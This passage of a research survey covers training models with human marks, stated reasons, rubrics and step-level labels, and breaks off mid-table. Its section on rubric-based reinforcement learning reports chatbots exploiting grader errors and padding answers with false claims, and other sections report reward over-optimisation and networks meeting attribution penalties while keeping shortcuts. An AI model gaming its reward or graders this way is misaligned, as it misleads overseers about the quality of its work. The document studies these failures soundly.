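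Reich and Schultz filled in the missing objects during training and matched the marks by content. This raised the advantage of VisFIS over a network without marks from 0.9 to 3.3 points under a shift in answers. On test questions with complete information, the advantage was 6.3 points. HINT, which had lowered accuracy on this dataset, now raised it by about one point. Correcting the lists required detailed annotations of every scene, which most developers do not have, so the larger gains show what good marks could achieve more than what to expect in practice.

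### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Changing the frequency of answers is an artificial kind of distribution shift. Moving from film reviews to reviews of products and restaurants is more natural, and it is the test that Katakkar and colleagues used. They tried two ways of training on marked phrases. In one, the network labels the review and also predicts which words the annotator marked. In the other, one network selects words, with the annotator's marks as a guide, and another labels the review after reading only the selected words. These are the results for the language model ELECTRA:

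| Test set | Labels only | Also predicts the marks | Reads only selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from the same collection | 93.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 72.8% | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Tweets | 67.5% | 72.5% | 66.7% |

Neither method helped on the original collection, where plot details and actors' names can also be useful clues. On Yelp, reading only selected words raised accuracy by almost 16 points. Words like "horrible" keep their meaning in restaurant reviews, which have no plots. The results on tweets show that the better method depends on the test.

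When ELECTRA also predicted the marks, it scored 84.5% on Yelp with only a quarter of the reviews marked, practically the same as with all of them marked.

The same researchers' results for a linear classifier, trained with the method of Zaidan and colleagues, suggest that marking phrases was a better use of the annotators' time than labelling more reviews. The classifier reached 72.0% on Yelp with 300 marked reviews, compared with 55.7% with 1,200 unmarked ones, and it also did better with the marked reviews on the other four outside collections. If the classifier has to work on outside collections, marking phrases is therefore worthwhile even for an annotator who takes four times as long to mark a review as to label it. However, the classifier trained on unmarked reviews was close to guessing on most of these collections, so it was easy to beat, and a pretrained network has a much better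 starting point.

For natural language inference, the marks were useless or harmful. ELECTRA's score fell from 96.0 to 95.0 on sentence pairs like those in training, and from 86.5 to 81.9 on pairs from a broader collection. Apart from the shortage of words that always support the same answer, Katakkar and colleagues found another possible reason, which is that sensible marks can mislead. They measured how many words the two sentences had in common, as a share of all the words in either:

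| | Second sentence follows | Second sentence contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 25% | 16% |
| Marked words only | 30% | 9% |

Marks that are each reasonable can together strengthen a spurious feature. To show that "there is a dog drinking water" follows from "a white dog drinks water", an annotator naturally marks the words that match. For a contradiction, the annotator marks the words that differ. Shared words are therefore more strongly linked to "follows" in the marked words than in the full sentences. A network that concentrates on the marked words would wrongly predict that "the man bit the dog" follows from "the dog bit the man", because the two sentences contain the same words.

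Katakkar and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and the task may not be the only problem. They mention that another group found significant gains on the same task, including on the broader collection, by using marks to guide the network's attention. Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly the network combines information from different words.

### Twenty-five photos

Marking a whole image collection would be expensive, so in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues examined how little marking is enough. They drew boxes around everyday objects in photos and rewarded the network for the share of its positive attribution that fell inside the right box. With boxes on 25 photos, 1% of the training set, this share rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on a tenth of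 the photos worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

The boxes also didn't need to be precise. Enlarging them by up to 50% made almost no difference, because the loss doesn't constrain which parts of a box the network uses. Results with an alternative loss, which rewarded equally high attribution everywhere inside the box, got worse as the boxes grew, because it trained the network to use the extra background.

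Models with more attribution inside the boxes did not usually give better answers. On test photos like those in training, they mostly gave slightly worse ones. The background is useful in those photos because a boat, for example, is usually on water.

A collection of bird photos gives better evidence that the marks steered the network. In the training photos, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so "waterbird" and "water" were effectively the same label. Rao and colleagues marked 1% of the photos, in some runs the bird and in others the background. They then tested the network on waterbirds over land:

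| Marked as relevant | Chose "waterbird" or "water" | Chose "landbird" or "land" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| The bird | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| The background | 37.2% | 62.8% |

The photos and labels were the same in all three rows, yet the marks moved the answers in opposite directions, which regularisation can't explain. But even with the bird marked, the network still answered according to the background in 44% of these photos.

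### Fewer examples, but at what price?

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that penalizing a network for wrong reasons is a poor way to teach it the right ones. The loss terms for right answers and right reasons can pull the weights in opposite directions, so the network hardly learns. Their method alternates between two stages. The first trains the network on labels as usual. The second blacks out everything in the image except the marked evidence, runs the result through the early layers, and trains one extra layer to make the full image's features resemble those of the blacked-out version. Only the extra layer changes in this stage, which prevents the two objectives from conflicting.

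Tao and Shokri tested this on simple drawings of triangles, drawings of foxes and cats that differ in head shape, and photos of two blue bird species that differ in beak size. With 60 bird photos, marking the beaks raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.0%. Across their tests, they report that training on labels alone required at least three times as many examples, and sometimes ten times.

Ross and colleagues' loss function did badly in this comparison. Tao and Shokri write that it "rarely outperforms" training on labels alone, although their figures for balanced data show it ahead in four of nine cases, including both tests on birds. The results varied so much between runs that most of these differences mean little.

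Using fewer examples saves money only if the reduction outweighs the higher cost of each example. Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a box at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as an image with only a label. If boxes cut the number of examples needed to a third, the total cost would still rise. The table applies these prices to their results for foxes and cats.

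| Training images | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with marks | $4.80 | 79.9% |
| 500 with labels only | $6.00 | 75.4% |
| 500 with marks | $24.00 | 87.4% |
| 1,500 with labels only | $18.00 | 88.1% |

Marks are a better use of annotation effort when the collection is small, but with a few hundred images, labels alone are just as good. Similarly, in the timed studies of words, the first few feature labels were the most valuable.

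Extra labels did not improve accuracy when the training images contained a shortcut. Tao and Shokri added a small square to each training drawing, in one corner for foxes and in another for cats, and tested on clean drawings. With labels only, accuracy was 62.0% after 50 examples and 60.1% after 1,000. With marks, it was about 73% in both cases, still well below the 90.3% that 1,000 marked drawings gave without the squares. Marking the right evidence therefore reduced the network's reliance on the squares but did not eliminate it.

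### A gradient of zero

Most of these methods share a weakness. The loss constrains an attribution, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that a network can learn to produce attributions that agree with human marks while still relying on a shortcut.

This can happen even in a very small network. Suppose the network's score for pneumonia depends only on t, the brightness of the stamp, which is 0 if there is no stamp and 1 if there is one. The score is −4 when t is below 0.45, rises steeply between 0.45 and 0.55, and stays at +4 above that. Every real scan has t = 0 or t = 1, where the score is flat, so the gradient is zero. The right-reasons penalty is therefore also zero, even though the stamp alone decides the diagnosis.

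Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this problem by penalising the largest gradient that can occur when the marked pixels change by up to a set amount, instead of the gradient at the training image itself. In the example, an amount of 0.5 would reach the steep part of the curve and reveal the dependence on the stamp, but 0.1 would not. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so they try three approximations: sampling random changes, searching for the change that gives the largest gradient, and calculating an upper limit on the gradient.

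The table gives accuracy on the group of test examples where each network did worst. The last column uses the best of the three approximations for each dataset, which somewhat favors the new method.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss of Ross and colleagues | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside them | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
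| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |
| Film reviews with a planted word | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |

The researchers put "spielberg" in front of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" in front of every negative one, and the ordinary network learned almost nothing except those two words.

In the skin lesion experiment, the network also satisfied the penalty without learning the right reason, but in a different way. Trained with the loss function of Ross and colleagues, it became almost completely insensitive to both the patches and the rest of the image. Its average accuracy across groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%.

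Ghitu and colleagues also found that much of the improvement from the older methods came from the penalty on weight size. On the digits, those methods' results changed greatly with the weight penalty but not visibly with the share of images that had marks. This is close to what Shrestha and colleagues found with random marks. The table therefore overstates the effect of the marks, because the ordinary networks had no weight penalty. The version with the upper limit is more convincing, since on the digits it needed no weight penalty and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no marks at all. However, it was sensitive to the number of layers, and the study reports no results for it on the largest networks.

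Marks on a fifth of the training examples were enough for the robust methods, but their quality mattered. Marks that were too small did little damage, misplaced ones did more, and ones that were too large did the most. The boxes of Rao and colleagues could grow by half without harm, but they showed what the network may use, so a box that was too large only let it use a little background. The marks of Ghitu and colleagues show what the network may not use, so one that is too large rules out some of the real evidence. An annotator who is unsure where the stamp ends should therefore mark too little of it.

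Agreement between attributions and human marks can fall while a network becomes more accurate. In Ying and colleagues' experiments on computer-generated scenes, the correlation between the two was 0.29 for ordinary training and 0.23 for VisFIS, which was much more accurate under distribution shift. Agreement predicted whether an answer was right only when the attributions were faithful, meaning that hiding the regions they rated as important changed the network's confidence. Among the most faithful attributions, answers with the closest agreement were right about 90% of the time and those with the least agreement about 12.5%. Among unfaithful attributions, accuracy was practically the same whatever the level of agreement.

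Better attribution would not solve the problem of features that nobody marked. Ghitu and colleagues warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may rely more on another. This could happen with the real hospital scans if someone marked only the metal token. Ross and colleagues add that marks are hard to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little to a person. A radiologist can draw a box around a token but not around a scan's overall contrast, which is one reason to look for features inside the network instead.

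## Experiments that ask people why they prefer an answer

Many of the features that matter in a chatbot's answer, such as tact and accuracy, belong to the answer as a whole, so an annotator can't mark them by drawing a box. Annotators usually pick the better of two answers instead. Some researchers have therefore asked people to explain their choice, or had a language model supply a reason. Others write down the criteria for a good answer and have a model apply them.

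### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison then changes the weight of a feature by

η × (1 − P) × (amount in the preferred answer − amount in the other answer),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice and η sets the size of the step. If the more accurate answer is also longer, preferring it raises the weight for length too, just as a spam label raised the weight for "Tuesday".

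Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and the usual training treats both explanations as equally plausible. As with the stamped X-rays, more comparisons help only if some of them separate the two features. Separating features can take a very large number of comparisons, because language models represent each option with thousands of numbers (4,096 in their experiments).

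### Features that reward models pick up

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in seven preference datasets. They trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers using about four features out of 32, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. On LMArena, where users vote on chatbot answers, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34 points.

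These are correlations, so they don't prove that annotators chose an answer because of the feature. But a reward model can learn a correlation just as easily. Preferences also differ between collections. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests, so a developer who combines HH-RLHF with LMArena votes trains on conflicting preferences.

Reward models can also exaggerate preferences in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. The reward models they tested disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. The added features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices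 and −0.12 with people's choices. Annotators of the training data had only slightly favored jargon, choosing the answer that used it 54.4% of the time when the other didn't, yet reward models disagreed with the judges on more than half of the jargon pairs.

When a reward model's ranking differs from the annotators', the model isn't always wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model that still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the 160,800 HH-RLHF comparisons it had trained on. The model had learned much of what its developers intended, scoring harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text, but it also added 0.81 points for eloquence. Revel and colleagues then had a separate language model judge which answers were more helpful or harmless. Its judgments matched the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as the annotators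 did both before and after this training, but on only 34% of the pairs it had ranked the opposite way both times. Many of the pairs in this second group were therefore probably mislabelled or hard to judge.

Newer reward models still have such problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality models and found biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, the order of the answers and the writing styles of particular chatbots.

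### The features a person doesn't mention

A person who explains a choice usually mentions the features that mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this tendency to learn from the features people leave out as well as the ones they mention. They tested this method on invented mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values.

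Their method first asks which of two mushrooms is better, then which colour is better, which smell, and so on. It combines the answers in a joint loss:

loss = (1 − β) × comparison loss + β × feature loss.

The comparison loss is the usual one for reward models. The feature loss applies the same formula to each feature separately, using only that feature's contribution to the score. A β of 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight, worked best.

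The method also asks the person which features mattered, and treats all the others as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose each mushroom has only two features, and a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison. The method swaps the values of the second feature and adds a comparison to the training data in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

To see why this helps, suppose the reward is w₁ × first feature + w₂ × second feature. The original comparison requires

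−10w₁ − w₂ > 0.

A model could satisfy this with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1, which ignores the poison completely. The swapped comparison requires

−10w₁ + w₂ > 0,

and the model that ignores poison fails it. Whatever the value of w₁, the combined loss for the two comparisons is lowest when w₂ is zero.

The number of new comparisons depends on how many features the person leaves out. If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions only one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one comparison into 32. If the person mentions three, the total is eight, and if they mention all six, there is nothing to swap. In simulations where a program answered every question perfectly, the full method needed the fewest comparisons to find the right rewards. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which fits these counts. The feature questions and the swaps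 each helped on their own, and comparisons alone did worst.

However, if a person forgets to mention a second feature that also mattered, 16 of the 32 comparisons will have that feature's values swapped, and some of those will have the wrong label. One omission can therefore produce many errors in the same direction. Peng and colleagues limit these errors by swapping only the values in the pair being compared, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

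Descriptions written by people are also messier than a program's answers. Peng and colleagues took descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", and had GPT-4 list the relevant features. The full method still learned faster than one that used only comparisons.

### A study of 36 people

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task. Twelve only compared mushrooms, another 12 also answered the feature questions, and the last 12 did both and wrote descriptions. The full method again gave the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered.

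However, the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report a rule they have been given, which is much easier than working out why one answer seems better than another. It doesn't show whether people know their own reasons.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that the full method didn't take significantly more effort than comparisons alone. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only 12 people. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger, so it could easily miss a moderate increase in time. Oddly, people who answered the feature questions took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but people who answered the same questions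 and also wrote descriptions did not. The researchers suggest that describing what matters is more natural than rating every feature, but chance differences between such small groups could also explain the result.

The method has two further limits that matter for chatbots. It assumes that a preference is a sum of preferences for separate features, but someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the colour or bounciness of balls. It also needs features that a program can swap, which is easy for the weights of two mushrooms but not for the toxicity of two paragraphs.

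### Correcting a model's guesses

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which people did express their own preferences. In their method, a language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses these reasons into ten named features, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. The researchers then had 450 people choose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films, with each person making 20 choices.

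A third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the others saw three statements of what that choice suggested about them. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change the statement's rating on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". Training penalised the reward model for moving away from the weights that these corrections implied, so the choices could still outweigh a careless correction. The table shows how each step changed the model's accuracy in predicting choices it had not seen.

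| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten named features instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding statements that people confirmed or removed | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding statements that people rated | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The one negative result was not statistically significant. The first row overstates the value of naming the features, because random directions are a weak comparison. When the researchers used the ten unnamed directions in which the options varied most, predictions were as accurate as with the named features for films, but not for dilemmas.

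The corrections helped most after the first few choices, and the advantage disappeared as people made more choices. The timed studies of word labels found the same pattern. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't compare corrections with extra choices that took people the same amount of time.

For films, participants who confirmed or removed statements clearly preferred the profile that included their corrections, even though it didn't predict their choices any better. A developer therefore can't tell whether stated reasons are useful by asking users if they agree with them.

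### Reasons written by a language model

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added reasons to comparisons of chatbot answers. They built on direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. If A is the preferred answer and B the other, their loss is

−ln σ(β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))) − γ ln π(reason),

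where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), π is the probability that the chatbot in training writes a text and π₀ is the same probability for the starting model. The first term is the usual comparison loss, in which an answer's score is how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it. The second term trains the chatbot to produce the reason when asked why A is better than B. β and γ are constants that the researchers choose.

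With the reasons, the chatbot needed as little as a third of the comparisons to perform equally well. Its win rate against the starting model was 8 to 9% higher with the same number of comparisons. It was also less likely to be long-winded or make untrue statements.

A language model wrote all of these reasons after seeing which answer had won, so the experiment doesn't measure human feedback on reasons, including how long people would take to write them or how good they would be. It does show that models with at most eight billion parameters, which take little compute to run, can write explanations that make existing comparisons more useful.

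The danger is that the model makes up a reason the annotator never had. Just and colleagues noticed that the trained chatbot gave significantly shorter answers when the reasons mentioned conciseness. If the annotators had preferred the shorter answers for their accuracy, training would have taught the chatbot a preference that nobody expressed.

### Written feedback during training

A reward model that works well at first can become unreliable during training, because the chatbot learns to write answers that score better than they deserve. The scores then keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to prevent this by repeatedly updating the reward model with an expert's written feedback on the latest answers.

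The "expert" was again a language model, much stronger than the one in training. Claude Opus 4.1 commented on short stories by the small model Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 commented on plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. As a benchmark, Ye and Benton trained both weaker models directly on the expert's scores. This training took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved with less expert feedback.

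| Reward model | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated with expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Grading instructions based on the feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the plans, new grading instructions were no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. Fine-tuning, which changes the reward model's weights, worked in both cases.

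Ye and Benton handled over-optimisation differently for the two methods. With grading instructions, they paused training every 50 steps and had the expert grade 100 new answers. If the expert's scores had dropped by more than one standard deviation, they rewrote the instructions. These checks and choosing between candidate instructions used most of the gradings, but it was important to catch over-optimisation early because it was difficult to reverse. The fine-tuned reward models were more robust, so updating them every few hundred steps was enough.

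The written comments seem to have made a difference. A reward model that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 training steps after every update, even though it received as many gradings as the most thorough version with comments. A model that received only the comments learned as much as one that received both comments and scores. However, the models that learned from comments also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and the score-only model didn't, so some of the difference could come from that reasoning.

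Even with these reductions, people may still have too much work to do. The fine-tuning on stories that needed the least grading began with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 at each update. If a human editor needed ten minutes to read and comment on a 1,000-word story, the first batch alone would take 500 hours.

### Rubrics

A rubric avoids some of this work because its author writes each criterion once and a model checks every answer against it. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If an answer meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3, its reward is 0.7.

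*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with reward models trained on comparisons between answers. A large language model wrote a checklist for each of a set of instructions taken from real conversations with chatbots. The same model then graded pairs of answers against the checklists, with help from short programs for criteria such as word counts. The researchers trained a smaller chatbot to prefer the better answer in each pair. In the control runs, other graders picked the better answer. IFEval and InFoBench test whether a chatbot obeys detailed instructions.

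| Grader | IFEval, lenient marking | IFEval, strict marking | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chatbot before this training) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Language model without checklists | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Same language model with checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same model did the grading in both, and only the checklists differed. Training without the checklists made the chatbot worse on all three measures.

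However, the title overstates the result. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, training with the Skywork reward model gave much better results than training with checklists. Checklists have a natural advantage on tests of detailed instructions, because those tests also consist of requirements to tick off. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that checklists also have an advantage over a judge that gives each answer a single overall rating.

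Language models wrote the checklists, so this comparison doesn't measure human effort either. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment with criteria that experts had curated, about 7.4 for each of 402 prompts. Training raised the number of perfect scores on 81 held-out prompts from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter. But the average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then fell. The experts had to curate about 3,000 criteria in total, so rubrics still take a lot of work when every prompt needs its own.

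### How chatbots exploit rubrics

Rubrics can fail because the grader misapplies them or because they leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small chatbot on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the grades.

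With the weak grader, the chatbot increasingly learned to exploit grading errors. Early in training on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes. They gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely covered the right general topic.

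A better grader didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the chatbot's medical answers before and after training with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

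This is probably because the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A chatbot can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, so the evidence is only correlational. The shorter answers in the *Autorubric* experiment show that rubrics don't always lead to padding.

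A comparison reflects everything the annotator noticed about the two answers, including faults that a rubric's author didn't think to list. Such an omission from a rubric affects every answer the chatbot writes. In the first checklist experiments, for example, the chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist that the response must address the request directly and without irrelevant information.

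*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. This makes it harder for the chatbot to rely on a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to be scored as "well-organized". It should help against tricks that exploit particular criteria, but it can't penalise faults that the full rubric doesn't cover.

### Removing one unwanted feature

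Developers who know that a reward model favours jargon or length can try to correct that feature alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues did so with a version of Peng's swap for text. They added pairs in which one answer was the other rewritten with more jargon or flattery, and labelled the rewritten one as worse. This trains the model to penalise jargon, not just to ignore it. The reward models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general benchmark. Movva and colleagues changed the labels of LMArena comparisons in which users had voted for harmful answers over refusals. This raised the reward model's safety score by 37% without lowering its overall performance.

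Both results come from fixed sets of answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that such tests can't show whether a correction has worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the chatbot trains after the correction and may start writing answers unlike any in the test set. For example, if the reward model also favours confident answers, a chatbot that no longer earns a higher score for longer answers may start to sound more certain instead.

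Lamparth and colleagues observed this when they trained a small chatbot with a length penalty, which subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. They used four random seeds per setting. The chatbot's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the problem. Ghitu and colleagues had warned of the same risk for image classifiers.

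Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking for such side effects by training a chatbot on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference training and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

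## Experiments on grading the steps of reasoning

Comparisons and rubrics grade a finished answer, whereas process supervision grades each step, so a solution can lose credit for a bad step even if its answer is right. Most experiments use mathematics problems whose answers a program can easily check, so step labels are worth collecting only if they improve a lot on checking answers alone.

### From step labels to a process reward model

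Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a grade-school problem, a correct solution and a language model's solution. The annotators marked the model's first major mistake, defined as a step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators, and the final training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

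In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Annotators rated each step positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

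A process reward model is a language model trained on such labels to predict, after each step, the probability p that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.98 each gives a solution score of 0.82. If one step drops to 0.3, the solution score falls to 0.25. The product also favours short solutions, because 30 steps at 0.98 score only 0.55 even if all of them are correct.

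A developer can have a language model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. The scores can also guide training. Uesato and colleagues had their model propose 96 versions of each step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate complete human solutions. The outcome-trained model needed one to four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. (Lightman and colleagues later summarised this result the wrong way round, as process supervision needing less data.)

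The models' reasoning did differ, with annotators finding mistakes in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correctly answered solutions and 11.4% of the imitating model's. Using a process reward model to choose among 96 solutions reduced the imitating model's figure to 3.5%, but a reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well, reducing it to 4.4%. The second reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that learning to recognise a correct step is easier than learning to work out the answer.

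With more labels and harder problems, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels. Their process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome model's training set was about ten times as large. In a smaller test where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions, step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The large process reward model supplied the labels for this test, so the results don't reflect disagreement among human labelers.

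### How often people disagree about a step

Step labels matter most on hard problems, where a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests how well models find mistakes in solutions. Among solutions with a right final answer, its annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those on the easiest problem set and 51.8% of those on the hardest.

Mistakes in such solutions are also hard to agree on. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time in the training solutions, after the researchers had removed the least consistent annotators. When they judged whether a solution with a right answer was sound, they agreed 87% of the time. That sounds similar, but most of these solutions were sound, so two people who approved nearly everything would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

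κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

People agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on which step contains it. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) with 18 solutions to physics problems, pairs of labellers agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised this to 64%. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had three people label each solution to problems in science and logic, and discarded about 15% of the data. In 8% to 28% of the remaining cases, depending on the subject, one of the three still disagreed with the other two.

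Rare disagreements about steps also add up over a long solution. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on at least 95% of steps but disagreed about at least one step in 22.9% of the responses.

Some of these disagreements have no obvious resolution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a faulty step can look plausible until a later step exposes it. Suppose a solution begins "let x be the price" without mentioning tax, and five lines later uses x as the price before tax when the problem needs the price after tax. One labeller might mark the definition as the mistake, and another might mark the line that uses it. Steps after a mistake are even harder to label, because they can follow correctly from a false premise. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*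 (2025), the vast majority of disagreements between annotators concerned such steps. Stopping at the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but labellers can still disagree about where the first mistake is.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically. They have a language model make several attempts to finish the solution from a given step, and they count that step as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.

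*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this way of labeling steps gives a wrong step a good label if the model later corrects the mistake, and a correct step a bad label if the problem is too hard for the model to finish.

Taking more samples reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 5% of the time from a particular wrong step and 10% of the time from a particular correct step.

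| Continuations sampled | Wrong step labelled correct | Correct step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 43% |
| 32 | 81% | 3% |

Xie and colleagues found that automatic labels from seven models matched human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. More data may not compensate for these errors, because a model that is good at repairing one kind of mistake will keep approving that kind of mistake.

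Their remedy has two parts. First, a language model reads each successful continuation and discounts it if it succeeded only by correcting the step in question. This raises agreement with the human labels to 67–71%. They then train a process reward model, replace any label that differs too much from the model's prediction, and train again. The table shows the results for a model trained on 128,000 solutions. The F1 score on *ProcessBench* combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions it accepts.

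| Method | F1 on *ProcessBench* | Right answers when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|
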